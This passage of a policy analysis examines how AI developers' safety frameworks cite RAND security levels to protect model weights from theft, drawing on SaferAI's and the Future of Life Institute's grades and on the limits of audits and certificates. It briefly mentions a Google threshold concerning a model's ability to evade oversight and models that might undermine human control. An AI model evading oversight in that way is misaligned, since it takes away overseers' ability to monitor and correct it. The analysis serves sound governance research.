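| G42 | Theft should be "highly unlikely" even for state-sponsored groups | Security goal in words | 90% |
| Google | RAND levels, with reasons for each | Security goal in words | 75% |
| Meta | Who may have access at each risk level | Security goal in words | 75% |
| OpenAI | No statement of how much security is enough | Security goal in words | 10% |
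| Google | RAND levels, matched to capability thresholds | Security goal in numbers | 50% |
| Amazon | Nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards | Security measures | 74% |
| xAI | "Appropriate information security standards" | Security measures | 0% |

These grades are better evidence for precise wording than for citations. G42 earned the highest grade for a goal it described in words, without citing any benchmark, and Meta received the same grade as Google. Amazon probably earned its grade as much for its three pages of detail as for the standards it named.

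The citation made more difference on the numerical criterion, where Google was one of two companies to score above zero. Google had not set its own figures for how strong an attack its security should withstand, but it got credit because RAND's levels include figures for the attacker's team, time and budget. A company that cites RAND can therefore give readers a quantitative goal without developing one itself.

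A common scale may also put pressure on companies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* argues that public grades could start a "race to the top", in which companies improve their frameworks to look more responsible than their rivals. Rivals and journalists can compare SL2 with SL3 much more easily than they can compare two differently worded assurances.

### An attacker with a team and a budget

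A promise of "appropriate security" doesn't specify whom the company expects to stop. Security that stops an amateur hacker can fail against an intelligence service. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, companies that sign the EU code must state a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers their measures should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups.

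G42 and Microsoft name attackers without citing RAND, but a term like "cybercrime group" could mean two people or two hundred. RAND's SL3 specifies the group's size, time and budget. A security team can plan a test attack around those figures, and a critic can argue about whether the company would withstand it.

The same definition can also carry over from one document to another. The SL5 Task Force is a non-profit that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's top security level by 2028 or 2029. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), uses RAND's definition of the attacker, with the same headcount and budget. The acknowledgments include senior security staff from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Starting from RAND's definition, people from competing companies can discuss what the level requires without first agreeing on the attacker.

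Thiergart and colleagues changed what SL5 protects. Besides the weights, their draft standard covers research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of a model, and it aims to prevent tampering and disruption as well as theft. If a company promised "SL5" without naming a document, readers would know what kind of attacker it had promised to defend against, but not everything it had promised to protect.

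### The same promise in two versions

A company might replace "we will protect weights adequately" with "we will meet RAND SL3". A promise rules out a situation if, in that situation, the company could not honestly claim to have kept the promise. In the table, the second promise means meeting RAND's goal for SL3, except in rows that mention RAND's measures.

| Situation | "We will protect weights adequately" | "We will meet RAND SL3" |
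|---|---|---|
| The company defends only against opportunistic hackers and considers that enough | Allows it | Rules it out |
| Ten professional criminals with $1 million and several months would probably get the weights | Allows it | Rules it out |
| An engineer with legitimate access could probably steal the weights alone | Allows it | Rules it out |
| The company settles for less than SL3 because its rivals' security is weak | Allows it | Rules it out unless the company changes its promise |
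| An employee keeps a copy of the weights on a laptop | Allows it | Rules it out only if the promise includes RAND's measures |
| Criminals steal the weights once, despite defences that would usually stop them | Allows it | Allows it, because SL3 systems should only "likely" stop such attackers |
| A state steals the weights with 100 people, a year and $10 million | Allows it | Allows it |
| Someone alters the weights without copying them | May rule it out | Allows it |

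The case for citing a benchmark rests mainly on the first four rows. In each, a company that had promised "adequate" protection could reply that it considered its security adequate, and nothing in its promise would prove it wrong. A company that had promised SL3 would have to argue about facts, such as whether one engineer could steal the weights. Those facts may be hard for outsiders to establish, but they do not depend on the company's opinion of its own security.

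In the last row, the vaguer promise may cover more, because "protect" could reasonably include preventing tampering, while RAND's levels deal only with theft. A company that replaces a vague word with a precise citation can therefore narrow its promise without appearing to.

### When companies mean different things by the same level

Critics can object that developers who cite the same benchmark may not mean the same thing by it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for developers, refers to one RAND benchmark in two ways. The section on cyberattacks calls for security that meets "the RAND SL3 security goal", while the section on chemical and biological weapons calls for "RAND SL3 standards", which could also include RAND's list of measures. METR probably meant the same thing both times, but two companies that copied different sections could end up with different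 obligations.

Google's level "2+" combines SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state, largely the attackers that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. These measures may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries. Google does not state how likely they are to succeed, and at its own level 3 it adds others, such as measures to stop anyone from getting access alone. The level numbers alone therefore do not show whether Google's 2+ is close to another company's SL3 or well below it.

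Defenders of citations can reply that even a loosely used level makes it easier to follow one company over time. If a company promises SL3 in one version of its framework and SL2 in the next, readers can see that it has lowered its target, even if they are unsure what it means by either level. They would learn nothing from a change from "robust" to "strong". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary on Google's April 2026 update, identified the move from SL2 to 2+ as a higher standard using only the published text and RAND's scale. Readers could also have spotted a reduction just as easily.

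But a developer can also weaken its promise without lowering the security level it cites, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it turned a requirement into a recommendation. Someone who tracked only the levels would have seen SL4 appear in Anthropic's policy and recorded an improvement.

A fallback clause can have a similar effect. Google may accept security below its recommended level if, for example, that security matches what other developers apply to similar models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, has described the same problem with risk thresholds. Fixed baselines give "consistency and clear benchmarks" but can hold back a careful company while its rivals take more risks. Baselines tied to what other companies do avoid this but can lead to "risk creep", a gradual rise in the risk that everyone accepts. Under Google's clause, the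 security Google accepts could fall along with its competitors' even if the recommended level never changes.

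## The case that a citation leaves the promise vague

A promise to reach RAND SL3 is more specific than a promise of "adequate" security, but few developers make it without qualifiers. The benchmark itself also contains vague terms, and developers publish little evidence of what they have done. Critics argue that vagueness at any of these points makes the whole promise vague, so a developer can cite a benchmark that looks exact and still commit to very little.

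### How vagueness carries through

Suppose a company writes that its security will be "generally aligned with RAND SL3." To work out what it has promised, a reader has to decide what "generally aligned" means, look up SL3, and then find evidence that the company's security fits.

"Generally aligned" has at least three plausible readings. The company may meet the SL3 goal by its own methods, meet it against most kinds of attack, or only be working towards it. Under the second reading, a company that can stop hackers but not a bribed engineer could call itself generally aligned with SL3.

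If the company drops the qualifier, the reader still has to interpret RAND's own wording. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" its attackers. RAND gives the attackers' headcount, time and budget in figures, but it doesn't attach a probability to "likely". This matters because attackers can keep trying. Suppose ten criminal groups of the kind RAND describes attack one after another, and each attempt is independent of the others:

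| Share of attempts the company stops | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|
| 99% | About 10% |
| 90% | About 65% |
| 60% | More than 99% |

All three companies could truthfully say that they would likely thwart such a group.

Even an exact goal would not show whether the company has met it. If the company publishes neither its measures nor its test results, outsiders can only rely on its word. A certificate helps only with the systems and controls the auditor examined.

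The capability threshold that triggers the security level can be vague too. Google recommends SL3 for models that speed up AI progress "substantially" beyond historical rates. Version 2 of its framework gave double the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that Google removed the figure in version 3.0. However precisely RAND defines SL3, a company can avoid applying it by deciding that its model has not reached the threshold.

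### SaferAI's grades

The most detailed evidence for the critics comes from that same study, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. SaferAI graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. It grouped the criteria under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, with each group counting for a quarter of the total.

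Two researchers drafted the scores and two more checked them for consistency. A score of 0 percent means the framework doesn't mention the matter, and 100 percent means it could hardly be better. SaferAI scored phrases such as "we may consider" lower than firm commitments.

Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

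These totals are weak evidence about citations. The criteria for security goals and security measures make up only about 6 percent of SaferAI's total, and most of the rest concerns other matters, such as risk modelling, board oversight and whistleblower protection. SaferAI also deliberately set a demanding standard. Its individual security scores are more useful, especially those for Google, which relied most heavily on RAND.

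| Criterion | Google's score | Best score | SaferAI's reasons for Google's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security goal in words | 75% | 90% (G42) | Google gives reasons for its levels but uses a "vague qualifier", and sets no level for models that might undermine human control |
| Security goal in numbers | 50% | 50% (Google) | RAND describes the attacker in figures but gives no probability of stopping the attack |
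| Precise security measures | 25% | 90% (Amazon) | Google lists possible measures without committing to them |
| Proof that the measures are enough | 25% | 50% (Amazon) | Google mentions penetration tests but doesn't show that its measures would meet the goal |
| Outside verification of the measures | 0% | 25% (Anthropic and OpenAI) | Google mentions none |

The "vague qualifier" is Google's phrase "generally aligned with". SaferAI objected to it under both criteria for goals, but still gave Google a combined score of 63 percent for security goals, the best of the twelve. SaferAI called the reasoning behind each level "especially good". Google wrote that reasoning, so part of its high score comes from its own explanation rather than the citation.

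Google ranked only seventh for security measures, with 25 percent. It described what each level "may include" instead of giving RAND's list of measures. Readers could therefore learn from the citation which attackers Google wanted to stop, but not how it would do so.

Other citations helped even less. SaferAI gave Magic, which cites RAND's report without naming a security level, 0 percent for setting a numerical goal and 10 percent for describing precise measures. Anthropic listed eight outside sources in its ASL-3 standard, but SaferAI found only "high-level outcome descriptions" of the measures there. It gave Anthropic more credit for the lower ASL-2 standard, which set out measures in six areas, including the company's offices, workforce and supply chain.

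SaferAI disclosed in the study that it helped write G42's framework, so G42's top score for a goal stated in words warrants some caution. SaferAI also acknowledged that reasonable graders could disagree about individual scores. But it published its quotations and reasons, so readers can check the objection to Google's qualifier without relying on the score.

### What has changed since the study

SaferAI graded version 3.0 of Google's framework and version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, both from 2025. Google kept its footnote on RAND in version 3.1, so the objection to the phrase "generally aligned" still applies. Readers also cannot look up Google's new level "2+" in RAND's report. Google still recommends no security level for its threshold on stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to evade oversight.

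Anthropic's score of 34 percent applies to a policy that is no longer in force. When Anthropic replaced its list of eight sources with a recommendation of SL4, it made the citation more specific but weakened its commitment.

Meta also published a new framework in April 2026, after the study. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected its evidence in June 2026. At that time, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was still at version 2, from April 2025.

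### The Future of Life Institute's index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers these newer texts. It compares nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. A panel of seven experts graded the companies from A to F. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a framework.

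The index credits Google with a "sound" mapping of its thresholds to RAND's security levels. But it finds that thresholds across the industry are "rarely quantitative", which leaves the public unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. By citing RAND, Google clarified how much security is required, but not when a model requires it.

xAI has the opposite problem. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI sets numerical thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control, but doesn't specify how its safeguards depend on them. Its promise on weight security is still only "appropriate information security standards". A reader can learn more about when xAI would consider a model dangerous than about how well it would then protect the weights.

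The index has no indicator for weight protection. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess companies' investment in this because they rarely disclose it. This supports the critics' point about evidence, because even a well-resourced reviewer that sent companies a detailed survey could not compare their actual weight security.

For safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute's index used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, so it isn't fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's findings. However, the institute's own panel decided the grades. The panel could weigh the indicators as it liked, so a letter grade doesn't show how much the RAND mapping counted.

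### The White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect model weights that cited no outside benchmark. Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined what the sixteen companies had disclosed by the end of 2024.

The research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, and the whole team settled the rest.

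Three of the indicators concerned weight security:

- The company works with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".
- It has a programme to detect insider threats.
- It limits access to people whose jobs require it.

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, which Wang and colleagues give as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The figures differ because Palantir's score is 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in the table of results. The next-lowest commitment, on outside reporting of flaws, averaged 34.4 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67 percent for weight security, while most companies scored zero.

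A zero means only that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The companies had not promised to publish evidence for this commitment, and some had good reason to keep security details private. Several also did little model development, so a promise about weights hardly applied to them. The scores therefore measure disclosure in 2024, before Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta published their current frameworks, and do not measure any company's security today.

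The phrase "appropriately secure" in the commitments leaves the standard to the company. The insider programme had to be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", but the company sets that benchmark too. A company with weak protection for all its secrets could meet it easily.

Wang and colleagues found that ambiguous wording was a core source of disagreement between the two scorers. They recommend that future commitments specify both a goal and the evidence that would show the company had met it. Citing RAND SL3 could supply the goal but not the evidence, because RAND's report doesn't require companies to publish anything.

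### What a vague citation still rules out

Defenders of citations can reply that even a vague promise to meet a benchmark rules some things out. If one person with $10,000 and a few weeks could probably steal a company's weights, no reasonable reader would call its security "generally aligned" with SL3, though the company could still call it "appropriate".

This reply defeats the strongest version of the critics' argument, that a promise is as vague as its vaguest word. The qualifier blurs the boundary, but RAND's figures still show roughly where it is. The reply is less helpful in close cases. If ten professionals with $1 million would succeed one time in three, the company and its critics could argue indefinitely about whether its security is "generally aligned" and whether it would "likely" stop the attack. Such disputes are more likely than a company claiming SL3 with almost no security.

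The reply also depends on how the framework words the citation. "Roughly in line with RAND SL4" rules out security that stops only amateurs, while OpenAI's "informed by" and Anthropic's old phrase "aligning where appropriate" rule out almost nothing.

Missing evidence makes a broken promise hard to detect, but it doesn't change what the company promised. If a company promises to meet SL3, an engineer who knows that one person could copy the weights can report a breach. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that in California a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If the promise is clear, an investigator with access to the company's records could check whether the company kept it, even when the public can't. This helps only if the company has made a promise, and Google and Anthropic merely recommend the RAND levels they cite.

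SaferAI also found some support for using outside standards. The best score for security measures was 74 percent, compared with 40 percent for safeguards against misuse. SaferAI suggests that companies may describe security more precisely because they can draw on established cybersecurity practice, which has no equivalent for misuse safeguards.

But a company without a citation can describe its security in detail instead of using a word like "appropriate", as Amazon did when it named its encryption methods and earned that 74 percent. Google's footnote on RAND rules out more than xAI's "appropriate" standards do, but Amazon's description is more informative about some specific safeguards, such as whether the company encrypts its model data.

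## The case for citing a benchmark's goals and leaving the measures open

Google deliberately left its security measures open, and SaferAI marked it down for not committing to particular ones. In the footnote that ties its security levels to RAND's, Google explains that it means RAND's "security goals and principles", not the concrete measures, and quotes RAND's warning that the lists of measures are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Google's reference therefore specifies a result, such as stopping cybercrime groups and insiders, and leaves the company to choose how to achieve it.

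### RAND's warning in context

Google quotes RAND accurately. The sentence comes from the chapter that introduces the security levels, where RAND also explains that the lists should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. RAND expected to correct the lists over time.

But RAND gives the measures more weight in the same chapter than Google's footnote suggests. It contrasts flexible general frameworks with standards for a single kind of system, such as FIPS 140-3 for encryption modules, which can be more concrete. It places its own lists "closer to the prescriptive approach". Shortly after the warning, it describes each list as an estimate of the "minimum requirements" for a system that meets the level's goal.

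So a company may need to do more than the list contains, and it may replace a measure with one that suits its systems better. But if RAND's estimate is right, a company that drops a measure without replacing it will probably miss the goal. According to RAND, a company can follow a very flexible framework and still be insecure, and a very prescriptive framework can draw a company's attention away from its own weak points.

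Google doesn't explain what it counts as RAND's "principles". The most likely candidates are the "bottom lines" that RAND gives for each level. At SL3, these include reducing the number of ways to reach the weights, assuming that attackers already have unexpected access, and building several layers of defence. If Google means these, it adopts somewhat more than the goal alone in its footnote, since a company with only one layer of defence would fall short.

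### Why developers prefer to cite a goal

Developers' main argument is that attacks and defences change faster than documents. Google expects its measures "to evolve substantially" and may choose them only when a model reaches a threshold, based on the threats at that time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) also says that security keeps changing as people find new flaws and fix old ones. It finds "limited consensus" on best practice in security. It says this about defining a well-defended target for testing AI models, but a developer that promises "best practice" in protecting its model weights also lacks an agreed standard.

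AI itself has sped up these changes. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director described to a US House subcommittee how quickly AI has improved at finding software flaws. In summer 2024, an AI agent found and patched one flaw in a widely used database program. By late spring 2025, researchers at Berkeley had used leading models to find 15 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, and that summer Google announced that its agent had found about 20.

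If criminals with AI tools can exploit a new flaw within hours, a company could meet the seven-day deadline for critical updates in RAND's 2024 list of measures and still miss the SL3 goal. The goal stays current because RAND defines the attacker by resources. As $1 million buys a more effective attack, a company needs stronger security to stop it, even if nobody edits the document.

The argument is weaker for basic protections. Meserole also told the subcommittee that new AI capabilities do not require new security practices, and he listed layered defences, penetration testing and access controls among the important existing practices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* had recommended all three in July 2024, along with a rule requiring at least two administrators to cooperate on critical tasks. Deadlines and other figures may go out of date quickly, but a developer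 could safely commit to a two-person rule for years.

A single list of measures also fits some companies badly. RAND's SL3 minimum for the security team is 24 people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger. A start-up with 300 employees would need 24 people, while a company with 180,000, about the size of Google's parent Alphabet, would need 9,000, even if most of its staff never work on AI models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) makes a similar point about safeguards built into models and the systems around them, though it leaves out organisational security. The Forum warns that its recommendations "may not apply to all firms in all situations".

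Lists can also encourage box-ticking. A company that expected critics to check it against RAND's SL3 list might set up the decoy weights, whose value many experts doubt, before fixing a more serious weakness that the list doesn't mention.

Developers also want to keep some measures secret. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from November 2024, recommends that developers describe their planned measures "to the extent possible" without making them less effective. Keeping measures effective is a good reason to hide the location of an alarm, but a weaker reason not to commit to items on RAND's list, which attackers can already read.

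### Anthropic's reason for leaving future safeguards open

In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on the safeguards that will be needed for models that don't exist yet. It therefore recommends a safety argument instead of a list of measures.

Anthropic reached this view after trying to specify the measures. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it explained that it had defined its ASL-2 and ASL-3 safeguards in detail but found it harder to specify safeguards for models several generations away. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined. It could have defined them to be easy to meet, but decided this would go against the spirit of the policy.

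Anthropic therefore leaves more open than Google does. Its recommendation would allow security weaker than SL4 if a developer could make the safety argument with it.

Anthropic's announcement also offers some evidence in favor of setting detailed requirements. The company reports that needing to comply with ASL-3 led it to develop stronger safeguards, and that the standard proved feasible. Its main example is a set of filters that block dangerous requests, which is weaker evidence about weight security. Still, the example suggests that a company may work faster towards a standard when it has written down what the standard requires.

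### Rules that fix a result and rules that fix a method

Regulators have long faced the same choice. To reduce a factory's air pollution, they can require a particular filter, or they can limit the pollution and let the factory decide how to comply. In *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead found that the second approach lets companies look for cheaper or better methods, but it depends on how well the regulator can specify, measure and monitor the result.

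Companies can also cheat on the measurement. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

Coglianese and David Lazer described a third approach in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), in which a regulator requires companies to study their own risks, write a plan and follow it. They argued that this suits industries where companies differ widely and regulators cannot easily measure results.

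| Kind of rule | What it fixes | Example for model weights | When it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | The method | Keep the weights only on servers, never on laptops | One method suits most companies | A company can comply and still be insecure |
| Outcome-based | The result | Be able to stop a cybercrime group with $1 million | Someone can measure the result | Nobody may notice a failure |
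| Management-based | The planning process | Run a security management system under ISO 27001 | Companies differ and results are hard to measure | A company can plan carefully but choose the wrong protections |

This research supports the developers' objection to a uniform list, since AI companies differ in size and infrastructure. It gives less support to citing a goal alone, which works only if someone can measure whether the company has met the goal.

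### Why resistance to theft is hard to measure

Nobody can measure resistance to theft as directly as an inspector can measure pollution with an instrument in a chimney, partly because known thefts of leading models are rare. A company that has never had its weights stolen may have excellent security, or no skilled group may have tried to steal them.

A clean record proves little. Suppose a company faces several independent attacks of the kind SL3 is meant to stop, and all of them fail. The table gives the number of failed attacks needed for 95 percent confidence that the company stops at least a given share of such attacks. The last column assumes the company pays for the attacks itself, as tests, at RAND's upper limit of $1 million each.

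| Share of attacks the company claims to stop | Failed attacks needed | Cost as paid tests |
|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 6 | Up to $6 million |
| At least 90% | 29 | Up to $29 million |
| At least 99% | 299 | Up to $299 million |

A large developer could afford the tests in the first row. Those in the third would cost more than most companies would spend on testing, and each could take ten professionals several months.

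Theft is also easy to hide. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, and a skilled one deletes the traces. A company that has detected no thefts therefore can't be sure there were none, and poor monitoring may even make its record look better.

Attackers also change their methods, so the calculation is too optimistic. If 29 attacks over the network fail, the next group may bribe an engineer instead, and the earlier failures are little evidence of whether that will work. The Frontier Model Forum describes the same difficulty for AI risks in general. AI developers rely more on expert judgement than nuclear engineers, who can often estimate risks from past component failures. AI frameworks must also cover deliberate harm, whereas aviation safety is mostly concerned with accidents.

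RAND's scores also rest on expert opinion, not on counts of successful and failed thefts, so a developer that cites only RAND's goal has adopted a result that RAND could only estimate.

### The developer as its own judge

Critics reply that a goal without measures or a test leaves the developer to judge itself. If a company hasn't implemented a listed measure, an employee or investigator can point that out. But when the company promises only that it will "likely" stop an attacker, its own security team decides whether it has succeeded.

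Google's framework illustrates the problem. When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google prepares a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, to support its review of deployment safeguards such as monitoring and user verification. For security, Google promises penetration tests and other assessments but doesn't mention a safety case. The framework's fallback clause also leaves the decision to Google.

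Anthropic will publish security goals and grade its own progress towards them. It also requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, though it said in February 2026 that its models did not yet trigger this requirement. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, accepts in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments can add confidence but says they do not replace a company's own safety processes.

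Missing details make self-assessment harder to challenge. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a critical commentary, finds that developers rarely specify which extra security measures they would apply to higher-risk models. It also finds that the timelines and process for adding protections to models used only inside the company are vague or missing.

But a company can choose its own measures without also judging whether they are good enough. In 2025 RAND studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, to learn how AI companies could strengthen theirs. The chemical industry is a close parallel. From 2007 to 2023, high-risk chemical plants in the United States had to meet security goals set by the Department of Homeland Security. Congress barred the department from rejecting a plant's security plan for lacking a particular measure, but the department could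 reject a plan that fell short of the goals, and its inspectors visited the plants.

### Measures as a default

A developer could also adopt RAND's measures as a default and depart from them only for stated reasons. Its framework might read: "We will meet the goal of RAND SL3. We will apply every measure on RAND's SL3 list unless we record why it does not suit our systems and what we have done instead."

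Citing a benchmark's goals and leaving the measures open would answer most of the developers' objections. A company of Alphabet's size could replace the 5 percent rule with a security team in proportion to its AI staff. A company that faced faster attacks could shorten the seven-day deadline for updates without explaining why, since it would be doing more than the list requires. Companies could protect sensitive details by publishing only the number of departures from the list and their general subjects, and showing the full record to an outside reviewer.

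The approach also fits RAND's intentions, and Google would not have to change much. Google now says that level 2+ "may include" certain measures. If it said the level "will include" them unless Google records a reason for omitting one, readers would know what to expect.

US federal regulations on electronic health records show how such a rule can go wrong. They require some safeguards and call others "addressable". Encrypting stored records is addressable, so a hospital that decides against it must document why and use an equivalent safeguard where reasonable. In January 2025 the US health department proposed making nearly all the safeguards mandatory, partly because some organisations had treated the addressable ones as optional. An AI developer could reduce this risk by requiring someone outside its security team to approve each departure before it takes effect.

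## Whether an outsider can tell that a cited level has been met

A developer that promises to meet RAND SL3 still has to show that it has done so. Outsiders can't inspect the company's servers, so they rely on certificates, audit reports, published test results or the developer's own word. The quality of this evidence depends heavily on which benchmark the developer cites.

### RAND's levels have no certifier

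RAND did not set up a scheme to assess companies against its levels. It called judging which real systems meet them "challenging and even controversial", because systems differ and experts disagree. As of December 2026, no other organisation appears to certify companies against the levels. The draft standard that Thiergart and colleagues published in May 2026 would give assessors a text to work from, but it covers only SL5.

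An assessor would first have to decide what success rate counts as "likely" in RAND's definition. One assessor could pass a company that stops 60 percent of SL3-strength attacks while another could require 95 percent, and both would be following the definition.

Some items on RAND's lists have outside assessors. The SL4 list includes FedRAMP High, and according to the website The State of AI, accredited organisations carry out FedRAMP assessments. A FedRAMP High authorisation would therefore be good evidence for one item on the SL4 list, but only for the cloud service the assessors examined.

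Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors secure access to confidential information so they can check developers' claims about safety and security, including protection against model theft. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" grade how much confidence an audit deserves, not how secure the company is. The first level matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Even the best current audits therefore can't rule out that a company has misled its auditor.

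### Checklists, simulated attacks and expert judgement

Without a certificate, an assessor could check a company against RAND's list of measures, hire a team to attack it, or ask experts for their opinion.

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist of measures | Whether each measure is in place on the day of the check | Whether the measures together would stop the attacker |
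| Simulated attack | That a particular route to the weights works, if the testers succeed | Whether other routes work, if the testers fail |
| Expert judgement | A view on the level goal itself, drawing on all the evidence | Whether other experts would agree |

A checklist is better at exposing weak security than at confirming strong security. RAND suggests using its benchmarks to see whether a company "consistently falls short of experts' expectations" for a level. A company that lacks half the SL3 measures and has no substitutes has probably not reached SL3, but one that has all of them may still fall short of the level's security goal.

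Simulated attacks are also better at revealing weakness than at confirming strength. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to stop 90 percent of SL3-strength attacks or only 40 percent. If one test attack fails, the probability that the company has the higher rate rises from 50 to 69 percent, but if the attack succeeds, it falls to 14 percent.

Real tests may be easier to withstand than this calculation assumes, because testers will not, for example, blackmail an engineer. But under RAND's SL3 list, the testers start with the company's code and a set of employee credentials, which many real criminals would lack. A company could also run four tests and announce only the one it passed. Outsiders would learn more if the company announced each test in advance and promised to publish the result.

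Expert judgement is the only method that addresses RAND's goal directly, but the answer may depend on whom the company asks. Some of RAND's experts thought that model weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary. The experts also agreed more about which measures belong on the lists than about which of those measures matter most. A company that chooses and pays its own expert could look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose limiting this risk with standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

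### What ISO 27001 and SOC 2 auditors examine

Unlike RAND's levels, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 have outside examiners, but the company decides much of what they examine. For ISO 27001, the company sets the scope. It also records in a "statement of applicability" which of the standard's reference controls apply, why, and whether they are in place.

An accredited certification body then reviews the documents and, in a second stage, checks whether staff follow them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. The auditor may refuse a certificate if the company assessed its risks badly or doesn't follow its own plan, but not merely because the plan covers only weaker attackers.

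For a Type I SOC 2 report, the accountant considers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked, usually over three to twelve months. The accountant lists any failures as exceptions, and may still give a favourable opinion if they are minor. The company can exclude the controls of a supplier, such as the data centre that houses its servers, in which case readers need the supplier's own report.

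Auditors in both systems check samples. Suppose staff made 400 copies of model weights in a year, each needing two people's approval, and the auditor examines 25 of them. If one copy lacked the second approval, the auditor has about a 6 percent chance of finding it. If four copies lacked it, the auditor would still miss all four about 77 percent of the time. Sampling works well for finding habitual carelessness, but a thief needs only one copy and may make it without leaving a record for the auditor to sample.

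| | ISO 27001 | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Accredited certification body | Independent accountant | Independent accountant |
| Subject | Security management and the controls the company selected | Design of controls on one date | Design and operation of controls over months |
| What the public can usually see | The certificate, with a short description of its scope | That a report exists | That a report exists |
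| What usually stays private | The statement of applicability and the audit findings | The full report | The full report, including exceptions |

Companies normally show SOC 2 reports only to customers and others with a business reason to see them, under a confidentiality agreement. A company can also publish a SOC 3 report, a shorter version without the detailed test results. NIST doesn't certify companies against SP 800-53, so a developer that cites the catalogue has no equivalent certificate to show unless it has been through a scheme such as FedRAMP.

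### Hypothetical: a certificate that misses the training cluster

Larch AI is a hypothetical developer that sells access to a chatbot. It holds a valid ISO 27001 certificate for "the development, operation and support of the Larch Assistant cloud service". It trains its models on a separate cluster, which its research team runs in a rented data centre. When training ends, the team copies the weights to the product's servers and keeps the originals for further research.

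| Where Larch keeps weights | Covered by the certificate? | Who can copy them |
|---|---|---|
| Product servers | Yes | Two engineers acting together |
| Training cluster | No | Any of 140 researchers, alone |
| Compressed versions for experiments | No | Any of 140 researchers, alone |

The auditor samples the approvals on the product servers and finds them in order. Larch then writes in its safety framework that its "information security programme is certified to ISO 27001", and readers assume the certification covers the weights. But a researcher who wants to sell the model can take the copy on the cluster without using any system the auditor examined. RAND lists such second copies among its attack vectors.

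An alert outsider might notice the words "cloud service" on the certificate and ask whether it also covers training. Larch could answer by adding this sentence to its framework: "The certificate covers every system that stores or uses the weights of our most capable models, including training clusters and research copies." Without such a sentence, a developer's certificate is weak evidence that its weights are protected from theft.

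### Whether certified organisations suffer fewer breaches

A certificate would still be useful evidence if certified organisations suffered fewer breaches. The British government reports that organisations using the controls in Cyber Essentials, a basic national scheme, make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference is probably because careful organisations are more likely to adopt the controls.

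Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson tried to correct for this problem in *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), which compared similar US hospitals, some of which had formally declared that they met federal standards for electronic records. Those standards include a review of security risks. The hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but did not keep improving the following year. Kwon and Johnson found no link between the declarations and malicious breaches by insiders.

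Both cases concern ordinary organisations and basic protections, and the hospitals declared their own compliance. The cases give some reason to expect that standards reduce common attacks, but little reason to expect that a certified organisation will stop a determined engineer or a well-funded group that wants one particular file.

### Defence contractors and NIST SP 800-171

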